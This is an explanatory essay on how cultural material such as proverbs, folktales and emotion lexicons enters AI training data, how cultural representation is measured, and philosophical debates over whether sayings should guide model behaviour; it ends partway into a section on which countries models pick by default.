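# Proverbs, Literature and Emotion Words in AI Systems: Whose Culture Is Represented and How It Is Sourced

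## What cultural material is and how it enters an AI system

In work on artificial intelligence, cultural material means the proverbs, folktales, literature and emotion words that people collect to train, guide or test an AI system. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Proverbs and stories record how people advise, warn and console one another, so developers use them to teach models about human life. They are also hard tests, since a reader can understand every word of a saying and still miss its point. Emotion words supply the categories into which software sorts what people feel.

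Researchers in this field have no agreed definition of "culture". *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of 127 publications on language technology, takes it to mean the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that grow out of people's interactions and change with them. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) adds that people argue over these things, and that power affects who prevails. Both points matter to anyone building a dataset, because it records one version of a culture at one moment.

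### Proverbs, tales and word lists

A proverb is a short conventional saying that people repeat to give advice or comment on a situation. The wording of "Measure twice, cut once" is about carpentry, but its gist, the lesson it conveys in use, is that checking first is better than making a mistake nobody can undo. In *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*, Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig (2026) sorted nearly 50,000 English-language proverbs by topic, using both the wording and a description of the gist written by a language model. When they compared the model's ratings of proverbs with human ratings, agreement was higher if the human raters had seen the model's version of the gist, although the overall pattern of results stayed the same. A written gist is an interpretation, and reading it seems to influence how other people interpret the proverb.

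For *WISDOM*, a test collection of 39,838 proverbs, Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) relied on native speakers to write or check the explanations. The instructions required annotators (the people who assign meanings or labels to items) to keep each proverb as the source or oral tradition gave it, including dialect spelling. The English explanation had to leave out any animals, food or relatives in the proverb and state the general idea, such as misplaced trust or the danger of haste.

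A folktale is a traditional story passed on through retelling, so it usually has many versions and no known author. The West African tales of Anansi the spider are an example. A literary corpus is a collection of written works selected for some purpose, such as all the out-of-copyright novels in one digital library.

An emotion lexicon is a list of words, each paired with the emotions its compilers think it expresses. "Funeral", for example, might be paired with "sadness". A label set is the fixed list of categories an annotator must choose from, such as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Chafik and colleagues have a label set for proverbs, with 20 categories that annotators settled on by comparing the themes in existing collections across languages. Applying these labels takes judgement, since a saying about an animal may belong under "Character, Ethics & Morality" rather than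 "Nature, Animals & Environment" if the animal stands for a person.

### Six routes into a model

Much of this material enters during pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. A proverb gets in when a crawler copies a web page that contains it. Engineers choose the crawls, the languages and the filters that remove pages they consider junk, but they don't choose individual proverbs, and everyone who writes online contributes to the text available to copy. Some of the engineers' choices have cultural effects even though they look purely technical. For example, a tokeniser, which cuts text into the units that the model works with, favours strings that occur often. Plum and colleagues describe research on Arabic in which this method broke up or poorly encoded common words and names that have several meanings.

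Post-training covers the later stages, in which developers train the model on instructions, preferences and reasoning tasks so that it behaves as they want. A proverb might appear here in a worked example that asks what the saying means and gives a good answer. The developer's data team decides which examples to write, buy or borrow, and it may have another model do the writing. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) reports that explicit cultural content declines sharply after pretraining, and it describes how several public datasets were made. Dolci Instruct combines existing collections with new data, some of it synthetic, while a large multilingual community wrote the Aya Dataset. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen found that dataset builders rarely consult the wider community when they design the task, even when native speakers write and check the data.

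Human raters compare answers from the model and mark the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model towards the preferred answers, either by fitting a second model that predicts the ratings or by training on the comparisons directly. Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if these leave out a response that a minority would have favoured, the ratings cannot reveal that preference. Ratings are also hard to interpret. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that a preference mixes agreement with an answer's values with its accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, and that people with different priorities can choose much the same answer. Feedback can also come from an AI, as it does for the users' prompts in UltraFeedback, another dataset that Sahu and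 colleagues examined.

A developer can also write principles for behaviour, sometimes called a "constitution", and have the model reason from them. In such a document, "Measure twice, cut once" would be an instruction to check before acting, not just a saying the model can explain. The people who draft the document choose which cultural material it includes.

Other documents enter the prompt only when somebody asks a question. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen describe a system for moral questions that stored culture-specific background in a search engine, retrieved the entries relevant to each question and added them to the prompt. The people who choose the entries and set how the search engine ranks them decide which background material the model receives. They can correct or remove an entry the same day, which is hard to do with a proverb the model learned in pretraining.

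A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models, can influence training even if none of its content enters the model, because developers work to improve the scores they can see. The choices of test writers therefore affect models. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) warns that translating an English test instead of writing a new one can import English-speaking assumptions about school curricula and common knowledge. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, cites the finding that 28% of the questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual version of a standard knowledge exam for models, require culturally sensitive knowledge. Tests written specifically about culture have their own bias. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* cites a review of 105 such tests, which found that 97.1% focused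 on majority groups. Developers also cannot tell from a bad score which of the other routes introduced the problem.

### Stand-ins for culture

Anyone who sorts material by culture needs something they can record, such as the nationality or mother tongue people report, because culture can't be counted directly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on the subject and found none that explicitly defined culture. Instead, 37 used geographical region, 35 used language and 17 used both. The reviewers call these substitutes proxies and consider using them sensible, up to a point.

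There is a reasonable case for grouping people by country. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared demographic variables in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes, and found that country produced the largest differences between groups. But a country label omits variation within borders and ties across them. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a dataset with one row for China will be wrong for part of the country. Such a dataset also has no row for diasporas. Groupings can be even broader than a country. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks and found one that put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

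Country labels also strongly affect what models produce. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had models answer European Social Survey questions as particular respondents in 30 countries. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated national averages were unrelated to the real ones (the median correlation across questions was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Richer profiles, with education, income and politics, brought no consistent further gain, and predictions for individual people remained almost useless. The models made assumptions about each person based on their country, and the other details in the profile did not change those assumptions. Wang used two small open models, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

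Language is an imperfect substitute for culture, although software can detect it automatically. People in Lagos, Delhi and London all write English, but they do not all show respect in the same way. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) measured how models change texts written in different varieties of English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed about 10% of the cultural markers on average while mostly keeping the meaning, and features such as honorifics and politeness conventions disappeared 1.9 times as often as vocabulary items. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared two model families against survey answers and found that better language ability went with a closer match to people's values in Portuguese, but not consistently in some other languages. Chafik and colleagues address part of the problem by recording the Arabic of Morocco, Egypt, Palestine and Yemen,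 among others, as separate varieties.

Religion cuts across both, so a label such as "Islamic culture" puts a Moroccan proverb and an Indonesian one in the same group. The label also leaves out how observant the speaker is. AlKhamissi and colleagues stress that one believer's answer reflects that person's own relationship with the tradition, so it cannot represent the whole tradition. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that studies of religion, like those of race and gender, tend to examine how models stereotype a group and seldom examine the group's own culture. They also observe that the demographic categories usually studied follow Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, gets little attention.

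Combining several indicators of a person's culture is better than relying on one. To recruit over 150 people from each of four Asian communities, Yao and colleagues checked nationality, ethnicity, place and length of residence, main language, family background and self-described identity, and accepted only people for whom these agreed. They then sampled across age, gender, region and ethnicity and kept every individual's answers. This mattered because estimates of a community's values shifted when they restricted the sample to particular subgroups. They still named the communities after countries (China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore). Bagheri Nezhad suggests treating any such stand-in as a partial view of a culture, which seems about right.

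### Absent, misdescribed, or forced into foreign categories

People who say a model "gets a culture wrong" may mean any of three separate faults, and fixing one may not help with another.

A culture may be missing from an AI system. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to recommend cities to people with interests such as art and museums. In 280 answers, it never named a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa, Central Asia or the Caribbean. Such gaps can begin with the data. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) emphasises that a language can be in vigorous daily use and barely exist in digital form. The way to fill these gaps is to obtain more material.

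A model may also cover a culture but describe it badly. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey ratings from 90 societies. GPT-5 was good at judging which behaviours people within a society find more acceptable than others (a mean correlation of 0.86), but poor at judging how societies differ over the same behaviour (0.27). Models can also get the emphasis wrong. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) found that three models overplayed some markers of national culture and neglected social customs and values that residents care about. Adding more text of the same sort would probably repeat such errors, so people who know the culture have to correct them.

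The remaining fault is to apply one culture's categories to another as if they were universal. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite MoralBench, which scores models using a theory of morality based on samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. Labelling feelings in every language with English emotion words carries the same risk. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for a system's lack of the interpretive frameworks needed to understand people's experiences. Someone has to change the categories, because annotators will sort any extra data into the same borrowed ones, which can make the problem worse.

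Every text leaves something out, so an omission alone is weak evidence of erasure. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, ask anyone who alleges erasure to specify what the output plays down, what knowledge it ought to reflect, which social or historical pattern makes the loss objectionable, and what a better alternative would look like. A summary that omits someone's nationality erases nothing if the original never mentioned it. Similarly, compilers can fairly leave Mexico's proverbs out of a collection called "proverbs of Spain", but not out of one called "Spanish-language proverbs".

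### The order of decisions

A developer first has to decide whether a saying should inform a model or guide its conduct, because a proverb the model only has to explain needs much less vetting than one it should act on. The developer then needs to know whose culture the existing data and model already represent, which shows what is worth collecting. The next step is to collect proverbs and their gists, then literature and folktales, then a vocabulary of emotions. Each of these needs annotators, a policy for when they disagree, and permission from people entitled to give it, who may want to keep some control. Somebody also has to record where each item came from and how good it is, starting with the first one.

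## Deciding whether proverbs and stories should inform a model or guide it

A language model might explain a proverb, quote it at a suitable moment, or let its advice influence how it behaves. A proverb that is valuable for one of these purposes can be useless or harmful for another. The same is true of stories, and readers also draw different morals from the same story.

### Knowing a saying, using it and acting on it

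A model needs the meaning of a saying as well as its wording. Speakers of Akan, the most widely spoken language in Ghana, may remark that a cruel or selfish man "is not a person". The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye explains in *African Ethics*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that this judges the man's character. The man is still a human being with rights, and other people still owe him moral concern. A model given only the English words could easily mistake the remark for dehumanising abuse.

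Using a saying well also requires knowing when it fits. *Unraveling the Knot*, a study of Akan proverbs, quotes a royal spokesperson who defined a proverb as a veiled statement that only the wise grasp quickly. *Bu Me Bε*, a collection of Akan proverbs, notes that an apt one is often the last word in an argument. One of its examples is "Though we carry gunpowder, we smoke tobacco", meaning that people should enjoy the good things in life even when in danger. A model could explain this proverb perfectly and still be wrong to quote it to someone who asks how to store fuel. Comparing the model's explanation with a native speaker's would not reveal that mistake, so someone who knows how people use the proverb has to judge the model's use of it in a conversation.

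Once a model acts on a saying, it matters whether the advice is good. A developer might put "Look before you leap" into a model's written principles, or reward answers that follow it, so that the model checks before deleting a file. Gyekye points out that a person can know and even accept a moral rule, yet fail to follow it. In training, the opposite could happen, because a worked example that explains a proverb approvingly may teach the model to approve of it, even if the developer wanted to teach only its meaning.

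It is tempting to get from a saying to an instruction like this:

1. People in a particular culture say P.
2. They use P to recommend doing A in a certain kind of situation.
3. Therefore the model should do A in that kind of situation.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first two lines describe what people do and the last is about what a model ought to do. The argument needs a further premise, such as "if people in a culture commonly recommend something, a model has good reason to do it". That is a moral claim, and collecting more proverbs cannot establish it, because proverbs are only evidence of what people say.

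It is easier to believe the weaker premise that advice people have repeated for generations is probably of some use. Lejarraga and colleagues take roughly this view in their study of English-language proverbs, where they describe proverbs as a store of values that proved adaptive over time. But a saying can survive because it suits the people with the most opportunity to repeat it. Advice that suits a person may also be wrong for an AI assistant. "Trust, but verify" is sensible for someone buying a used car, but an assistant that applied it to everyone might demand proof of identity from a user asking for a recipe.

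### The advice in 49,528 English-language proverbs

If a developer accepts the weaker premise, it matters a good deal what proverbs recommend and whether they agree. Lejarraga and colleagues collected 49,528 proverbs from the main entries and listed variants in seven published dictionaries, after removing duplicates. They used the language model Gemma-3-27B to classify whether each proverb, presented with a generated explanation of its gist, offers guidance on how to act or decide, and then which side it favours on nine dimensions of judgement and behaviour. Two trained research assistants answered the same questions for a random sample of 500 proverbs.

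The model rated 67.1% of the proverbs as prescriptive, meaning they offer guidance, and the human raters rated 73.8% that way. Most of the rest are descriptions like "Every rose has its thorn". Guidance was most common on subjects people can do something about, such as preparation, prudence and moderation. It was least common on fate, mortality and suffering, where proverbs tend to console or explain. A developer looking for instructions in proverbs about death would find few and would probably have to invent some.

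For the prescriptive proverbs, the results on the nine dimensions were as follows.

| Choice | Overall direction of the advice |
|---|---|
| Risk or caution | Caution |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | Long-term, the clearest result of all |
| Honesty or deception | Honesty |
| Kindness or malice | Kindness |
| Trust or suspicion | A moderate lean towards suspicion |
| Autonomy or compliance | Sharply divided; the model saw a lean towards autonomy that people did not |
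| One's own or others' interests | Divided; people saw a lean towards one's own interests, the model did not |
| Equality or hierarchy | Divided; people saw a lean towards hierarchy, the model did not |
| Cooperation or competition | Divided, with an average close to neutral |

The researchers measured contradiction with a "polarity" score, which is 0 if all the recommendations favour the same side and 1 if they split evenly. Autonomy versus compliance scored about 0.65 with both the model and the human raters. The lean towards suspicion appears in the average ratings, which reflect how strongly a proverb favours one side, but not in the polarity score, which counts only direction.

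These contradictions are a serious obstacle to using proverbs as rules. "Many hands make light work" and "Too many cooks spoil the broth" are both good advice, and a person chooses between them based on the situation. Lejarraga and colleagues similarly compare the proverbs to a repertoire that people draw on as circumstances require. A model trained to obey both sayings would still need a way to tell which one applied, because neither saying includes that information.

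The disagreements between the model and the human raters are few but important. On self-interest and hierarchy, the raters found the proverbs harsher than the model did. The study does not establish why, but Gemma's developers may have trained it to give considerate, egalitarian answers, which could have affected how it interpreted the proverbs. If so, a developer who asks a model to extract a tradition's wisdom will partly get the values of the company that made the model.

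The human check is also weaker than it looks. The model's ratings correlated better with the average of the two raters' scores than those scores did with each other. But averaging removes some of the noise, which raises the correlation. If every pair among three equally good raters had a correlation of 0.5, each rater would have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of the other two. Across the overall results for the nine dimensions, the correlation between the model and people was 0.74 with the gist and 0.69 without it, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 between the two people. Each of these figures is based on only nine points. The published answer scales for honesty and equality also have no option for "strongly" favouring the opposite side, although the method describes five options throughout. If the raters and the model used the scales as printed, the scales pushed the averages towards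 honesty and equality.

None of this makes the broad findings on caution, honesty and kindness implausible, but it is harder to say whose culture they represent. Five of the seven dictionaries cover American or British proverbs, and the folklorist Wolfgang Mieder compiled or co-compiled three of those. The other two are worldwide collections, one of which is advertised as having over 20,000 adages from more than 120 languages, nationalities and ethnic groups. The corpus may well contain a lot of material from elsewhere, but it is all in English, compilers chose it with English-speaking readers in mind, and it is often uncertain which people a proverb came from.

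The results were similar across all seven dictionaries. That could mean that people everywhere face similar problems and reach similar conclusions, or that compilers prefer sayings their readers will recognise. Lejarraga and colleagues call for research on non-English collections that belong to identifiable cultures. Until then, the finding that proverbs favour caution has been shown only for proverbs in English-language dictionaries. It also doesn't show how often people hear such advice, because the researchers gave a forgotten saying the same weight as one in daily use and could count a saying with five listed wordings five times.

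In *All for one and one for all*, Morrow compared the best-known proverbs of six countries, including Somalia, Korea and Slovenia, and found strong overlap in the social behaviour they concern. The overlap was less convincing in a large international database whose contents were harder to verify. However, Morrow began by selecting proverbs that reflected behaviours known from evolutionary research, so some of the similarity came from the selection itself.

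### Whether a people's sayings express its philosophy

Better sampling would not settle whether a collection of sayings expresses what a people thinks. African philosophers have argued about this for decades, largely in response to *Bantu Philosophy*, a 1940s book by the Belgian missionary Placide Tempels. Tempels claimed that speakers of Bantu languages share a theory in which power is the essence of being, not just something that beings have. He thought that they could not state the theory themselves and that Europeans had to state it for them. Alexis Kagame, a Rwandan priest who knew his country's proverbs, tales and poetry extremely well, also looked for a shared Bantu philosophy but rejected Tempels's central claim about power.

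The Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji thought Tempels and Kagame had made the same mistake. In *African Philosophy, Myth and Reality* (1983), he calls it the "myth of primitive unanimity", the assumption that everybody in non-Western societies agrees with everybody else. He argues that if Tempels and Kagame disagree about what the Bantu believe, the disagreement can't be settled, because no text sets out the philosophy they claim to interpret. Readers who disagree about Hegel or Confucius can go back to what each philosopher said. In *On 'African Philosophy'* (1983), Hountondji adds that proverbs and tales aren't presented as philosophy, so an interpreter who treats them that way can attribute his own opinions to a whole people. He also complains that intellectuals speak for their people without being asked.

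A dataset could have the same fault if a developer collected 2,000 Akan proverbs, had a model summarise the values in them, and labelled the result "Akan values". Nobody could check the summary against the Akan people's own statement of their values, because they have never made one collectively.

Gyekye's use of proverbs is more careful than the kind Hountondji attacked. He draws on Akan maxims to argue that African ethics centres on character and that people acquire their character through their actions. According to one maxim, nobody is born with a bad "head", and Gyekye observes that teaching children through proverbs and folktales would be pointless if character were inborn. He also insists that a moralist who says "To possess virtue is better than gold" means it to apply to everyone, just as Socrates meant his claim that virtue is knowledge to apply beyond Athens. Recording such a maxim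 only as an Akan belief ignores the speaker's claim, which might be true or false.

In *Tradition and Modernity*, Gyekye (1997) denies that tradition has any inherent authority and argues that people should accept or reject parts of it on normative or practical grounds. He counts concern for other people's welfare among the strengths of African cultures, and the inheritance system and traditional attitudes to science among their weaknesses. Although Gyekye takes proverbs very seriously, he does not think a saying is right because it is old, so his view does not support having a model follow proverbs simply because they are traditional.

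Kwasi Wiredu, who was also Akan, drew on the same language and its sayings but often reached other conclusions. In *Can Philosophy Be Intercultural?* he objects to Gyekye's description of Onyame, the Akan God, as the "absolute ground" of the universe. He argues that a ground, in logic, is a reason for asserting something, so a being cannot be one, and he thinks the phrase brings Western metaphysics into an Akan idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* compares the two philosophers' very different accounts of the Akan concept of a person. If two philosophers with this background can differ so much, a developer should not expect one native speaker to settle what an Akan saying implies.

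One reasonable objection to Hountondji is that he defines philosophy as explicit argument by individuals, which almost guarantees that a body of anonymous sayings won't qualify. Someone with a broader definition could agree that no people is unanimous and still find serious thought in an oral tradition. Appiagyei-Atua, who reads Akan proverbs as part of an African philosophy of human rights, accuses critics of traditional thought of negating their own cultural past. The accusation may be fair to some of them, but it doesn't explain how to tell a correct interpretation from an invented one.

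The Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka took a more practical approach and interviewed people with a reputation for wisdom. Oruka (1990), in *Sage Philosophy*, presents seven "folk sages" and five "philosophic sages", all by name. Folk sages know their community's beliefs well but fall back on those beliefs when challenged, whereas philosophic sages assess them for themselves. Oruka (1994), in *Las preguntas básicas sobre la filosofía-de-los sabios en Africa*, explains that the interviewer's job was to provoke the sages while recording them on tape. When he asked one man about death, the man told him to go and ask his dead grandparents. Another argued that death is as good as life, since without it there would never be enough food or room for everyone. Oruka played that recording at the man's funeral, and some of the mourners were relieved to hear it.

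The interviews contain plenty of disagreement. Paul Mbuya Akoko told Oruka that his own people, the Luo, had been wrong to think their god was theirs alone. He reasoned that several gods of similar power would fight and throw nature into chaos, yet dogs reliably give birth to dogs. Njeru wa Kanyenje dismissed both religion and witchcraft as frauds. These disagreements are better evidence against unanimity than Hountondji's argument because they come from actual people. But Oruka chose whom to interview and pushed them to argue, so he established that such critics existed but not how common they were.

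Oruka also suspected that many proverbs began as the remarks of particular wise men and women, whose names were lost as others repeated them. Someone building a dataset could draw on his method by asking people what a proverb means, then whether they agree with it and why.

### Deciding which advice a model should follow

Proverbs that demean women are a hard test for any policy on whether proverbs should inform a model or guide it. The Dutch scholar Mineke Schipper collected more than 15,000 proverbs about women for *Never Marry a Woman with Big Feet* (2003). The title comes from a saying among Sena speakers in Malawi and Mozambique that a man should not marry a woman whose feet are bigger than his own. Schipper reads the feet as a metaphor for ability or standing, so the advice is to avoid a wife who might outdo her husband. She found similar messages in languages from every part of the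 world.

A model should know this proverb. A historian may need it explained, and so may a woman who has just heard it from her future in-laws. A novelist might reasonably want a disagreeable uncle to quote it. Deleting such sayings would also remove evidence of how people have talked about women. But using a culture's sayings to guide a model is a problem, because this one is as genuine as "Honesty is the best policy".

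One response is to have models follow only the values that all cultures share. The findings on honesty and kindness lend this some support, and so does Gyekye's distinction between two kinds of universal value. Some values are universal because human beings need them to function and flourish. Others begin in one culture and become universal because everyone else adopts them. But Schipper's collection counts heavily against using agreement between cultures as the test, since warnings about capable women turn up all over the world. A universalist can reply that the shared core consists of what people can justify, whether or not they repeat it. This is a good reply, but it means the developer has to defend honesty and kindness directly, and the proverbs only illustrate the result. Broad values also leave many cases open. Two families can both value honesty and disagree about whether a doctor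 should tell a frail grandmother that she is dying.

Another response is to defer to each culture, so that the model follows Sena sayings with Sena speakers and English ones with the English. This is attractive because a foreign technology company has little business telling people how to marry. Oruka accepts that a statement can be wise in one culture and ridiculous in another, although he thinks some statements hold across all of them. But people within a culture disagree. A model that deferred to Luo tradition about God would have presented Mbuya Akoko with a belief he had rejected. A Sena woman who asks for advice about her engagement has not agreed to the proverb merely by speaking Sena.

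Deference works better for conventions, such as greetings, forms of address and how openly to contradict an older person. What is polite in a place depends largely on what people there consider polite, so local usage is the right evidence. It is poor evidence on whether a man should avoid an accomplished wife, because a widespread custom can still be unfair to the people it restricts.

The remaining option is to let the people affected decide which sayings should guide a model. Hountondji would probably have liked the spirit of this, because he wanted Africans to debate their ideas freely among themselves instead of performing their differences for a Western audience. He stressed that such debate requires freedom of expression. A procedure for deciding also makes particular people answerable for the choice, and they can reverse it if it turns out badly.

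But participants could vote for the proverb about feet. Young women might be too few to prevent it, or might not feel able to object in front of their elders. Organisers could insist that everyone's voice counts equally, but that is already a moral commitment, which some participants may reject. Defenders of the procedure do best to admit this. They can make equal standing a condition of taking part, and rule out in advance any guidance that treats some of the people affected as inferior.

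People can find grounds for equal standing in their own traditions, though critics may call such a condition a Western import. The Akan judgement that a cruel man "is not a person" leaves his rights intact, and Gyekye argues from within African thought that a community should care as much about individual rights as about social responsibilities. Other parts of the same traditions may still oppose equal standing.

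Of these options, a procedure with that condition seems the most defensible for any advice a model will act on, and deference seems the most defensible for matters of convention. The participants should discuss a proverb as a proposal and write down the reason for accepting it, and the developer should train the model on that reason. "Check before doing anything you cannot undo, because a delay usually does less harm than a mistake" is less memorable than "Measure twice, cut once", but a model can use it to judge when the advice applies and when to ignore it. The proverb about feet would fail at this stage. If a man asked whether to marry a woman who earns more than he does, the model could mention the saying but should give it no weight in its advice.

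## Measuring whose culture the data and the model represent

A developer who has approved a few hundred Akan proverbs would benefit from knowing, before collecting more, how much the training data already contains about Ghana and what the model does with it. Auditors can sample the data and count what it is about. To examine the model, they question it and compare its answers with a reference point, such as an even spread of countries or the views of people who live in Ghana. Both audits are needed because a model may make little use of material in its training data, or may produce fluent text about a place from very little data.

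### Counting what the training data is about

Training data can include billions of web pages, too many to read, so an audit starts with a sample and a decision about what to record for each item. The language of a text, the place it is about and the place it came from should be recorded separately because they can differ. A Canadian tourist's blog post about a funeral in Kumasi, for example, is in English, about Ghana and from Canada. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) audits five collections of captioned images. It counts only the countries that the captions and their metadata refer to, and makes no claim about where the photographs or photographers came from. It also excludes captions that point to no country, then calculates each country's share of the rest. Readers need both that share and the proportion of captions excluded, because if 90% of captions point to no country, a country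 with 20% of the remaining captions appears in only 2% of the collection.

*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels two large collections of pretraining web text by cultural topic and by region, inferring the region from web addresses. Every combination of region and topic had some text, but the amount varied more than 100-fold between regions. Benchmarks were missing for 21% of the combinations, so a developer who added text for those would have no ready-made way to tell whether it helped.

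*AtlasNLP* (2026) counts the datasets that language researchers publish. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4% of the links between a dataset and a country, while no dataset explicitly represents 39 of the 197 countries. The count covers only one research community's publications, so good datasets for those 39 countries may exist elsewhere.

### The cultural share at each stage of training

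Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the AI company Cohere's research arm, compared the stages of training by tagging 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. They used a language model, Command A, to tag each item by subject, task, place and culture, and a separate program to identify its language.

The culture tag has four main values. "Knowledge" covers facts and traditions, "preference" covers shared attitudes, "dynamics" covers how people behave in a particular situation, and "bias" covers stereotypes. Two other values mark looser cultural references and no cultural content. In the tagging model's instructions, a question about what to give at an Egyptian wedding is an example of dynamics, adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees is a loose reference, and a question about Mount Everest has no cultural content. A question about the meaning of a proverb would presumably count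 as knowledge.

| Dataset | What it is for | Items tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web pages | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Training on instructions | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Training on preferences | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training on reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Training on instructions, written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68.0% |
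| PRISM | Training on preferences, from a multilingual community | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI systems | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

The researchers call the decline a "culture funnel". The drop from web pages to reasoning problems is very large, but the cultural share doesn't fall at every step. Developers typically train on preferences after instructions, yet the preference dataset UltraFeedback has a higher share than the instruction dataset Dolci. The paper describes the preference data as containing less culture, which is true of the number of items and of several individual subjects, but not of the total share. Maths explains much of the difference, because it makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci items. Without the maths, the share in both datasets is between 18% and 19%.

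The Aya Dataset is also for post-training, but its share of cultural content is slightly higher than that of the web pages. So post-training data doesn't have to be low in cultural content. The amount depends on who writes the examples and what they are asked to write about.

Some of the gap between the web pages and the rest comes from the method. The researchers tagged the whole text of each web page but only the prompt of each post-training item, not the answer. A long page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question is. The researchers reason, fairly, that a prompt with cultural content will get an answer with cultural content, but a prompt without any can get one too. "Plan a menu for my daughter's wedding" names no country, yet the answer might assume a white cake and a champagne toast, which an audit of prompts would miss. Tagging prompts can also overcount cultural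 content. Under the tagging instructions, translating a passage from Russian into Korean counts as a loose cultural reference, and about 95% of translation tasks in the pooled data got a cultural tag, whatever the passage was about.

The samples also differ from the full datasets. For CulturaX, the researchers took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so 65% is not the share in the full collection. For Dolci, they left out code and tool use before tagging, so the share in the full dataset is probably below 12%.

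As a check, native speakers of six languages, three for each version of the task, tagged a sample of Aya prompts. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People mostly agreed about place, with scores of at least 0.71 in every version except Korean. Their scores on culture were between 0.24 (French) and 0.57 (Korean). The model's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. The researchers attribute the low scores to the difficulty of deciding what counts as culture. They are probably right, but the low scores still limit what the figures can support. The gap between 65% and 0.8% is large enough to remain even if many prompts were mislabelled, but the gap between 12% and 18% might not be.

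The place tags are more dependable and may be more useful to someone planning a collection. Among the Spanish items in CulturaX with both cultural content and a place, 31.5% concerned Spain and 13.5% Mexico. A developer who added Spanish web text to reach Mexicans would therefore get more than twice as much about Spain as about Mexico. In Portuguese, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. Adding languages to a dataset kept increasing the number of places it covered, but the share of items with cultural content soon levelled off. Translating an English maths problem into Swahili, for example, adds a language to the dataset without adding cultural content.

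### Training with the tags

Sahu and colleagues also used the tags to train Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. Their training data was a version of Dolci with 50,000 English prompts translated into 66 other languages, about 3.1 million items in total. In one experiment, they further trained the finished model on only the items with cultural content, about 15% of the total. In another, they trained the pretrained base model on all the items, with the tags attached to prompts and answers. They removed all the tags from half the prompts and dropped other tags at random. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same items without tags.

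| Test (% correct) | Finished model, before and after training on cultural items | Pretrained model, trained on all items without and with tags |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (judging behaviour by local norms) | 70.8 → 71.0 | 65.4 → 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | 32.8 → 32.0 | 30.0 → 29.0 |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 67.0 → 67.0 | 41.3 → 47.3 |
| MGSM (school maths) | 60.1 → 55.1 | 55.1 → 55.1 |
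| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 → 51.9 | 44.9 → 47.2 |

Training on the cultural items alone lowered the model's maths score by 5 points and produced almost no gains. Attaching tags worked better, raising scores by 8 points on local norms and 6 on stereotypes. Scores on everyday knowledge fell slightly, which makes sense because a tag adds no facts about, for example, what people in Ethiopia eat for breakfast. Tags may help the model detect when a question depends on local custom, and so use information it has already learned.

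I wouldn't be a good reason to expect eight points from tagging any dataset, though.

The tags also recorded subject, task and place, so the experiment can't show that the culture tag made the difference. Each figure comes from a single run. The result also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the tags lowered the NormAd score from 70.6 to 66.9 in English and from 68.6 to 64.7 across languages.

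### Which country a model picks

If someone asks about family life without naming a country, a model has to pick one or keep its answer general. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests which places models choose when told to pick one. The researchers, from the University of the Basque Country and Cardiff University, prepared 1,320 questions, such as "What is the role of neighbors?", on 66 topics and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. They then used another model to list the places in each answer, and its lists were accurate for 98% of the 264 answers they checked by hand.

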